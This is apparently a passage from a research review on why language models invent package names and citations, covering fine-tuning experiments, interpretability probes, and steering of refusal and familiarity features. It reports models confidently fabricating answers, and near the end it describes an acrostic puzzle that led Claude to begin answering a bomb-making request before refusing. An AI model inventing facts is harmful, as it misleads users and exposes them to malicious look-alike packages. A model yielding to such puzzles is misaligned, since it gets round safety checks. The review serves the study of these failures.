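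People seem to weigh examples differently from language models. When 22 English speakers chose between the two endings, the analogy program that counted each word once matched their choices best. GPT-J matched them less well, and GPT-4's choices matched theirs on only 44 per cent of "-ive" words and 40 per cent of "-ous" words. Hofmann and colleagues argue that both models depend too heavily on how often individual words occur. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2026) later found that models' success with made-up words depended more on the size of a language's community than on how complex its grammar was. We would expect this if models need many examples, because larger communities usually write more text.

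If models form package names in the same way, there is no sharp boundary between composition and faulty recall. When a name follows a rule with thousands of examples, the model would still produce it if any one example were removed from the training data, so the name is clearly composed. But a single very common word, such as "manipulativeness", can determine the result of an analogy. Removing that word might change the result, even though the model has recombined parts and hasn't misremembered any one name.

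Analogy also predicts that invented package names should resemble heavily used packages more than they resemble the typical package in a registry, because the names that programmers write most often should have the most influence. Researchers could check this in the package data, but existing counts are based on how close each invented name is to its nearest real neighbour and don't include that neighbour's popularity.

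### Learning what to say when the answer is missing

Experiments with made-up names show how a finished model behaves, but only training experiments can show what causes that behavior. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. They first tested which questions Llama 2 7B, now an old model, could already answer, and called the rest unfamiliar.

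Suppose the fine-tuning examples include questions whose answers the model doesn't know. It can't easily learn a separate answer to each, but it can reduce its errors by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess". If L measures the error between a prediction P and the target answer s(i), the blind guess is the P that minimises

Σ L(P, s(i)),

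where the sum covers only the unfamiliar examples. The question doesn't appear in the formula, so the blind guess is the same for all of them. With the usual error measure, P equals the frequencies of the target answers.

To test this, they fine-tuned the model on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. In one version, the answers to the unfamiliar examples were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, half were B and half were C. The two resulting models behaved alike on familiar test questions. On unfamiliar ones, the first model's answers approached an even spread over all four letters, while the second's approached an even split between B and C.

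The researchers repeated the test with trivia questions. A model trained on the true answer to every example gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar examples gave that reply more often instead. A third model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but these were assigned to questions regardless of familiarity. It gave that reply about equally often whether or not it knew the answer. The model's use of "I don't know" therefore depended on which training questions had that answer, not just on how many did.

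Kang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train models under two reward schemes. In both, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. Abstaining lost 3 points under the first scheme and none under the second. On a question with four possible answers, a random guess scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, which is better than abstaining under the first scheme but worse under the second. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained under the first scheme guessed more and the model trained under the second abstained more.

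Kang and colleagues trained otherwise identical models under different rewards, and the rewards determined whether a model guessed. Kalai and colleagues' argument about test scores lacked this kind of direct comparison. Kang and colleagues used short answers and one small model, but their result supports the explanation that models invent names at all because they fail to abstain.

A model fine-tuned on package recommendations it hadn't already learned would pick up what a recommendation looks like, and its blind guesses would take that form. This may help explain why the medical models accepted nonce words as drugs, if nearly all the questions in their extra training were about real treatments. But a blind guess doesn't depend on the question, so this can't account for the name arangodb, which clearly does. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers only entirely unfamiliar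 questions and that many real questions are partly familiar. Most invented names probably belong in that middle range, where the model knows the product and the naming conventions but not the name.

Kang and colleagues found that errors in longer answers can also come from the reward model, which can misjudge unfamiliar claims. If its training data included high scores for claims it couldn't check, it later scored invented ones too highly. They trained a more cautious reward model on examples written by Llama 2, so that the unfamiliar claims in its training data were mostly false and had low scores. When they used it to train a model to write plots of films and books, 80 per cent of the claims in the plots were true, compared with 54 per cent under the ordinary reward model and 45 per cent without reinforcement learning.

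The cautious reward model also made the text less specific. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, a television puppet show, the model without reinforcement learning described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. The model trained with the cautious rewards called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is nearly right and contains no invented names.

### When confident errors begin

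In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked how a model with 44 million parameters learned invented facts during its first training. They made up people with unique names and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and home city. They trained the model on short biographies that expressed these facts in varied wording, then tested it on new wordings so that it couldn't succeed by repeating sentences.

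Learning went through three phases. The model first learned how common each value was overall, for example how many people were born in each city. It then stopped improving for a while, and this plateau lasted longer when there were more people. During the plateau, the model developed the internal connections it needed to look up facts by a person's name. It learned facts about individuals only after the plateau.

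Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on people who weren't in the training data. During the plateau, it gave roughly the right overall probabilities for their details. Once it began to learn about the people in the data, it also became confident in wrong details about the unseen people, though less confident than it was about people in the data.

"Hallucination" here means overconfidence. By the usual definition, the model would have hallucinated from the first phase on, by producing false biographies of strangers. Suppose there are 200 equally common birthplaces. A model on the plateau gives each a probability of 0.5 per cent, so it names a different city almost every time and is nearly always wrong. Later it may give one wrong city a probability of 60 per cent and repeat it in most answers. The answers are equally plausible in form, but the later model prefers one wrong city much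 more strongly.

A strong naming habit can make a model repeat an invented package, but misplaced confidence about a particular name may also explain why some invented names recur and others don't. In the biography experiment, no convention linked a person's name to a birthplace, so convention can't explain the model's confidence. An unfamiliar name may partly match the names of people the model has learned about and bring up their details. That would be a form of faulty recall, although the confidence alone isn't enough to show that this happens.

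A much larger model, OLMo-3-7B, also learned the general pattern before the particular items. Mo and colleagues examined versions of the model saved during training and compared how strongly it associated the names of real and fake drugs with the right class. The endings of names began to influence the model before it learned the drugs that it recognises only by their full names. A model that has read little about a package will therefore probably learn how similar packages are named before it learns that package's name.

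When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on biographies of new people, it quickly lost many of the facts it had learned about the original people, before it had learned much about the new ones. Including some of the original biographies in the fine-tuning data reduced the damage but didn't prevent the initial loss. Fine-tuning a model on a list of recent packages to stop it from inventing them might therefore make it worse at recalling older ones.

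### From small models to large ones

Artificial data lets researchers change one thing and hold the rest fixed, which is why Kang and colleagues could attribute different guesses to different training answers. But it also leaves out much of what makes invented names realistic. Zucchet and colleagues deliberately chose facts that a model can't work out from one another, so no convention could have led their model to the right birthplace. A model can usually work out part of a package name from the product. The biography experiment is therefore a better guide to the arbitrary part of a name than to the systematic part.

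Results from small models may also change with size, and not always in the same direction. In the benchmark of impossible requests, larger models did much better on mathematical impossibilities but only slightly better on nonexistent packages. In the drug experiment, larger models relied more on name endings in the multiple-choice test, but Mo and colleagues examined the internals only of models with about 7 billion parameters. Leading models are far larger and go through much more post-training, so the specific layers and percentages may not apply to them. The general findings are more likely to apply, because they also appear in large models' answers. For example, Llama 3.1 70B and the Gemini models also tended to choose the definition that matched a fake drug's ending.

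None of these experiments removed one real name from the training data to see whether an invented name disappeared with it. Researchers could test this by training small models on install commands. They could leave arangojs out of the data for every model and mongodb out of the data for half of them, then ask each model for the ArangoDB package. If the models wrote arangodb equally often with and without mongodb in their data, the invented name would not depend on mongodb, and composition would be the better explanation. If arangodb became rare without mongodb, that one package would be its source.

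## What happens inside the model when it invents a name

A model's output doesn't show whether the model internally distinguished an invented name from a real one. If the model had a usable internal sign that a name was unfamiliar, that would rule out the strongest form of the composition explanation, in which the model produces real and invented names in the same way. We would then need to know why the model answered anyway.

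### How researchers read and change internal activity

Each layer of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, represents a token as a list of 2,048 numbers. A single number rarely means anything, so researchers look for fixed combinations of the numbers, called directions, that rise and fall with some property of the text.

A probe is a simple program that learns such a direction from labelled examples. Its accuracy is evidence about the model only to the extent that it does better than a program given only the wording of those examples. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained a probe to tell whether a question concerned events after Qwen's training data ended. The probe was right 98.2 per cent of the time, but a program given only the wording of the question was right 95.2 per cent of the time, mostly because the questions mention years.

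A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each list of numbers from a few parts. If x is the list, d(j) is the direction that belongs to feature j, a(j) is how active that feature is and b is a constant, then

x ≈ b + Σ a(j) d(j).

Training penalises the autoencoder for errors in the rebuilt list and for using many features at once. The autoencoder Kazei used for Qwen has 32,768 features, with 50 active at a time. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "unknown name".

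Probes and autoencoders show only that a direction and a behaviour occur together. To test for a causal effect, researchers steer the model. They add the direction to the list while the model is running,

new x = x + α d(j),

where α sets the strength. If the behaviour changes, and random directions of the same size don't change it, the direction can cause the behaviour. It still doesn't follow that the model relies on that direction when nobody is steering it. One can test this by removing the direction and checking whether the behaviour disappears.

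### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features that distinguish names a model has facts about from names it doesn't. They tested what Google's Gemma 2 models could say about nearly 35,000 names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the names in between.

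For each feature, they calculated the share of known names that activated it at the name's last token, and subtracted the share of unknown names that did. A feature that is active on 90 per cent of known players and 10 per cent of unknown ones scores 0.8. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of name, so a feature that separated known from unknown players but not cities ranked low. To find features that mark unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. The best features were in the middle layers, somewhat later than those where Mo and colleagues found that drug endings take effect. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), an audit of the two top features in the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, places the known-name feature in layer 13 and the unknown-name feature in layer 15.

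The known-name feature is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-name feature is active on the altered versions "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". All three altered names follow the conventions for their type, and two are only one or two edits from a real name. A conventional form is therefore not enough for the model to treat a name as familiar. The researchers also tried 283 titles released after the training data ended, and the unknown-name feature was more active on them than the known-name feature's pattern would suggest for ordinary songs.

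Ferrando and colleagues used steering to show that these features can affect whether Gemma answers. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names of each type. It declined some of them without steering, and almost all of them when they added the unknown-name direction. With that direction added, it also declined to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. When they removed the direction from the model's weights, it declined far less often. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made Gemma invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

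The effect of steering depends on its strength. Without steering, Gemma generated Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, one of the unknown players. With α at 200, it generated a reply that it had no access to such information. At 500 it described him as a professional soccer player, and at 800 it changed his surname to Barnhart. In the main test, α was between 400 and 550, which is about twice the size of the model's own activity at that point. Removing the direction doesn't push the model outside its normal range in this way, so that test is better evidence that Gemma uses the direction.

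Ferrando and colleagues found the features using autoencoders trained on the base model, but the same features also affected refusals in the chat model. So pretraining seems to produce the familiarity signal, and post-training then seems to link it to refusing.

The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between tokens. In Gemma, early heads gather a name's pieces into its last token, and later heads carry facts from there to the point where the model writes its answer. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, two of these later heads extract words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA". These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced this attention even for known names, and adding the known-name direction increased it.

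If these heads extract little from an unfamiliar name, a model that answers anyway has to rely on other information, such as the type of answer the question requires and what the name looks like. Gemma's answer about Barnhorst fits this, since the surname looks German. Ferrando and colleagues didn't trace where that answer came from, but composition would work this way. They found similar but weaker effects on refusals in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

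### A default of declining

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues used a tool related to sparse autoencoders to trace which features raised or lowered the probability of a particular word in the model's answer.

One of their examples is Michael Batkin, a name Claude doesn't recognise. When Claude continued the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport he plays, it apologised and said that it couldn't find a record of him. In the second case, features related to sport made Claude more likely to name one, but a group of "can't answer" features had a stronger effect.

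These "can't answer" features receive input from features active whenever Claude is talking with a user, so Claude declines by default. Names also activate "unknown name" features by default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppress both groups, and Claude answers "Basketball". To test this, Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the familiarity features in the question about Batkin, and Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the known-answer features in the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical".

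Features specific to Jordan raised the probability of "basketball", and so did features that respond to the word "sport" and raise the probability of any sport. For Batkin, only the general features could contribute. This closely matches the division of a name into a systematic part and an arbitrary part, since the general features supply the kind of answer and the specific ones determine which answer it is. The finding is the most direct evidence so far that an invented answer comes from part of the process that produces a correct one, although a sport is a choice from a short list and a package name is not.

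Claude also made an error that nobody induced. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it said it couldn't name one with confidence. The familiarity features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to name a paper. So its familiarity with Karpathy's name seems to have suppressed its default of declining, even though it couldn't name one of his papers.

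In this example, the model failed to abstain and also recalled a paper wrongly, attributing a real title to the wrong authors. The same mechanism may help explain the invented package arangodb. Lanyado's question named ArangoDB, a product that appears in many web pages. If ChatGPT has features like Claude's, its familiarity with the product could have suppressed its default of declining to answer, even if it couldn't retrieve the package's name. Nobody has tested this on package names.

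Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they have found only part of the mechanism and that they chose examples for which their method worked. Contrary to their expectations, strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. Most of the successful interventions also needed strengths well above the features' normal activity.

### A model that answers by default

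Kazei found a different default in Qwen3-1.7B after testing it on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some asked about well-known facts, some about obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and some about events after the training data ended.

| Questions | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the training data ended | 95 | 147 | 246 |

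Qwen never declined a question about an earlier event, however obscure. For example, it confidently named the wrong winner of Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars. It seems to have declined other questions because they appeared to be about recent events, not because it lacked the answers.

Qwen's internal activity just before the first word of its answer showed whether it was about to decline. A probe of this activity distinguished upcoming refusals from wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more accurately than the best program that used only the question. One autoencoder feature was active in every refusal and in 49 per cent of wrong answers. Kazei added that feature's direction to the model's activity on 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly, and in all 30 the most likely first word became the start of a refusal.

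But when Kazei steered with the probe's direction, only 30 per cent of the answers to such questions went on to decline, although 97 per cent began with a typical refusal opening, such as "As of". The others went on to give an answer. Forcing Qwen to begin with those words, without changing its internal activity, had about the same effect. The direction therefore controls how the answer begins, and those opening words produce the rest of the effect.

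When Kazei steered Qwen the other way, making it harder for the model to decline, it wrongly answered 77 per cent of 30 questions it had originally declined. Under the same steering, at least 93 per cent of the answers it had originally got right stayed correct. Suppressing refusals therefore mostly led the model to invent answers when it lacked the fact, rather than give correct answers it had withheld.

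Kazei also searched all 32,768 features for one that marks wrong answers as the refusal feature marks refusals, and found none. The features most associated with wrong answers reflected the topic, the phrasing of the question or the format of the answer. Kazei concludes that when a fact is missing, Qwen's ordinary process of answering produces a wrong answer. This is close to the strongest form of composition. However, the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in Qwen's activity, so the rest could contain a marker of wrong answers.

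*HalluSAE* (2026) reports features linked to particular kinds of error. Texts that activated two of these features consistently contained a wrong number, and texts that activated two others contained one entity in place of another. These findings are compatible with the lack of a feature shared by all wrong answers, because a model could have a separate feature for each kind of error. The features for replaced entities would be especially relevant to faulty recall if they stayed inactive when the model gave the right name.

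### Do the findings conflict?

Kazei describes the result for Qwen as the reverse of what researchers found in Gemma and Claude, where the default is to decline and familiarity suppresses that default. Much of this contrast reflects a real difference between the models. Given the same questions, Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5 per cent of the recent ones it didn't answer correctly, compared with 37 per cent for Qwen. Gemma 2 2B was in between.

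The choice of questions could also contribute. Ferrando and colleagues put an unfamiliar name in the question and asked for a fact about it. Many of Kazei's questions, such as one about the 1968 Oscars, contain nothing unfamiliar and ask for a name as the answer. Even a model with Claude's default might answer such a question, as Claude did when asked about Karpathy. However, Kazei also used PopQA, a public set of questions that name their subjects, many of them obscure. Qwen declined 1.7 per cent of these and Llama 62.9 per cent, so the type of question can't explain the whole difference.

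Gemma is also a weaker example than Claude of a model that declines by default. Ferrando and colleagues showed that an active unknown-name feature makes Gemma decline, but not that Gemma declines unless something stops it. Without steering, it answered many questions about names it didn't know. The conflict is therefore mainly between Claude and Qwen, and both findings can be correct because these are different models with different training.

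Kazei suggests that post-training determines whether a model declines or guesses by default. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes training the model to decline questions that it had been answering confidently and wrongly. Kazei found no equivalent in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma, though its absence is less clear for Gemma because Ferrando and colleagues quote a passage from Google's report about training data that encourages refusals to reduce hallucination. Kazei's explanation is plausible, since Kang and colleagues could make a model decline or guess by changing its training examples. But nobody has given Qwen the post-training that Llama received, so other differences between the two families could still explain why their defaults differ.

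The two models also differ in how well their internal activity predicts whether an answer will be correct. Kazei trained probes to make this prediction for PopQA questions before the first word of the answer. The probe for Llama did 24.9 percentage points better than the best program given only the question, and 20.8 points better when Kazei left out the refusals. For Qwen the advantage was only 4.4 points. It was 5.8 points for a Qwen model with more parameters than this Llama, so size doesn't explain the gap. Before answering, Qwen therefore has at most a weak signal of whether it is about to be wrong, but Llama has a usable one, which contradicts the strongest form of composition.

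Ferrando and colleagues found a moderate signal of wrong answers in an earlier Gemma chat model. One feature was active on text about unknown or undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. When a wrong answer was paired with a correct one, the feature was more active before the wrong one about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The model had answered all of these questions, so the signal didn't stop it from giving wrong answers.

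### Neurons for citation fields

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) looked inside language models for the source of errors in the references the models wrote. They had nine open models each write about 12,000 references on 50 computer science topics, in lists of 5, 10 or 15. Software then checked every field against the publication database OpenAlex, and another model with web search reviewed the doubtful cases.

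Author lists had the lowest accuracy in every model. In lists of 15 references, the most accurate large model for authors, a version of Qwen2.5-32B with extra training on reasoning, got 13.3 per cent of author lists right, compared with 35.8 per cent of titles and 36.5 per cent of years. This may be partly because an author list has several names, any of which can be wrong. The first two references in a list were the most accurate, as we would expect if a model begins with the papers it recalls best and then has to invent more.

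The ordinary Qwen2.5-32B gave correct DOIs in 53.5 per cent of references but correct titles in only 40.2 per cent. This is surprising, because a DOI is one of the most arbitrary parts of a reference. The software looked up the DOI first whenever there was one, so it may have counted some working DOIs as correct when they belonged to other papers. Ansari also found real DOIs attached to the wrong work in published papers.

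Chen and colleagues then trained probes on this model's activity as it processed the finished references. When tested on the same field they were trained on, the probes distinguished a wrong entry from a correct one in 81 to 92 per cent of pairs. On a different field, they did so in only 46 to 59 per cent, which is close to chance. They conclude that the model represents errors in each field separately. This agrees with Kazei, who found no single feature common to all wrong answers. The probes transferred better between fields in Mistral-Small-24B, though, so the degree of separation varies between models.

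These probes may be responding partly to how an invented entry looks. Naser's program, which saw only the text of a citation, rated the invented citation as more likely to be fake than the real one in 87.6 per cent of pairs, about as well as these probes did. The two figures come from different data, and Chen and colleagues didn't compare their probes with a text-only program, which would have helped show whether the probes detect more than appearance. If each probe had learned the typical appearance of a false title or a false author list, we would also expect it to fail on the other fields of a citation.

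To test for causes, they measured how much each of about 1.8 million neurons, the basic units within each layer, contributed to its layer's output. They selected the neurons whose contribution reliably predicted errors in a field: 224 for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs. They then multiplied the activity of each group by four, or set it to zero, while the model wrote new references. The table gives the share of correct entries in the field whose errors the altered neurons predicted.

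| Field | No change | Activity multiplied by four | Activity set to zero | Random neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 4.7% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 8.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 27.7% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 31.6% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 38.1% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Amplifying the neurons reduced accuracy in every citation field, and Chen and colleagues treat this as their clearest evidence that the neurons cause errors. But they didn't amplify random neurons for comparison, so some of the drop may come from disturbing the model, regardless of which neurons are amplified. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced accuracy to zero for author names and to 2.4 per cent for DOIs, which looks more like a general breakdown than an effect on titles.

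Silencing the neurons raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points for titles and 6.2 for authors, hardly changed it for DOIs, and lowered it for years and venues. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so a gain of six points is about six references, which could easily be chance. The control result is also puzzling, because silencing a few hundred randomly chosen neurons out of 1.8 million lowered title accuracy by more than 16 points. Perhaps even a small disturbance leads the model to list different papers, in which case differences of this size are weak evidence of what particular neurons do.

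The study therefore gives stronger evidence that a model's activity distinguishes correct from incorrect fields than that a few neurons produce the errors. Chen and colleagues altered neurons in only one model and only on topics from one discipline, so it is unclear whether the method would work for other models or disciplines.

### Are these features the model's own units?

An autoencoder's features are one description of a model, and another may fit equally well. Kazei found a refusal direction in Qwen in three ways: from a probe, from an autoencoder feature, and by searching for the direction that most increased the probability of a refusal opening. The three directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart, where 90 degrees would mean they had nothing in common, yet each made Qwen begin its answers like refusals. At most one of them can be exactly the direction Qwen uses, and possibly none is.

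The same doubt applies to the known-name and unknown-name features in Gemma. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* distinguishes whether a feature can steer a model from whether the model itself uses it. Removing the unknown-name feature makes Gemma refuse less often, which suggests that Gemma does use something close to it. The evidence for the known-name feature is weaker because it comes mostly from adding the feature's direction at high strength.

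These studies also cover few models and few kinds of name. All the models except Claude 3.5 Haiku have open weights, and most have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Gemma's features work for players, films, cities and songs, but nobody has tested them on software packages. Ferrando and colleagues supplied the unfamiliar names, so their results show how a model responds to an unknown name it reads. A name the model is about to write may not activate the same features.

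### Recognising an invented name afterwards

A model can often recognise an invented package name once the name is complete. Spracklen and colleagues asked four models "Is [package name] a valid Python package?" about real and invented names that the models had produced earlier. For each category, real or invented, precision is the share of names the model puts in that category that belong there, and recall is the share of names belonging to that category that the model identifies.

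| Model | Own names: precision | Own names: recall | Other models' names: precision | Other models' names: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| CodeLlama | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

CodeLlama classified most names as valid, whether or not they were, so the figures are probably averages over real and invented names. A model that accepted 95 per cent of real names but rejected only 25 per cent of invented ones would have an average recall of 0.60. Gemma 2 2B had a similar bias. When Ferrando and colleagues asked whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

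Spracklen and colleagues suggest that the models implicitly understand their own patterns of error. But GPT-4 Turbo was slightly more accurate at judging other models' names than its own, so it doesn't seem to need special access to how it produced a name. A simpler explanation is that it recognises packages that appear often in its training data. This ability may not extend to citations. The models that Xu and colleagues tested did worse than chance, though that may reflect how the researchers scored the answers.

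A model may recognise a name that it couldn't produce correctly, because it has only part of the name while writing it. When it has written "arango" and must choose the next piece, there is no complete name to recognise. In Gemma, the features that respond to familiarity activate at the last token of a name. If package names work the same way, a signal that "arangodb" is unfamiliar can appear only after the model has written "db". By then the install command is complete, and the most likely continuation is the next line of code.

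Lindsey and colleagues observed this kind of delay in a different task. They gave Claude a puzzle in which the first letters of four words spelled "bomb", and asked how to make one. Claude refuses when a user asks this directly, but here it wrote the word and began to answer. Separate features supplied the letters without first combining into a representation of the whole word. Features for harmful requests became active only after Claude's answer had named what it was describing, and Claude began to refuse at the start of the next sentence. When Claude wrote rhyming verse, however, features for possible rhyme words were active before it began the line. It isn't known whether a model represents a package name as a whole before writing it.

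The form of the question also matters. A model can answer "no" when asked whether a package is valid, but an install command has no place for that answer. The models that Dasu and colleagues tested wrote instructions for most of the nonexistent npm packages users asked them to use, though they might have rejected some of those names if asked about them directly.

When a model invents a name such as arangodb instead of abstaining, it may have the information it needs to reject the name, but only after writing it or when somebody asks about it. Training the model to decline unfamiliar questions wouldn't necessarily help, because the question about ArangoDB is familiar and the model lacks only the answer. It would need to check its answer before giving it to the user.

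Spracklen and colleagues tried such a check by asking each model whether the packages it had named were valid. If it rejected one, they had it write a new answer without that package, up to five times. DeepSeek's rate of invented packages fell from 16.1 to 13.0 per cent, and CodeLlama's from 26.3 to 25.5 per cent. CodeLlama accepted most of its inventions as valid, so a small improvement was to be expected. But if DeepSeek had caught 78 per cent of its inventions and its replacements had been no worse than its usual answers, its rate should have fallen to about 5 per cent. The replacements were probably worse, because they came from the questions for which the model was most likely to lack a real name. The researchers told it to avoid the rejected package but didn't tell it that it could leave the package out without naming another.
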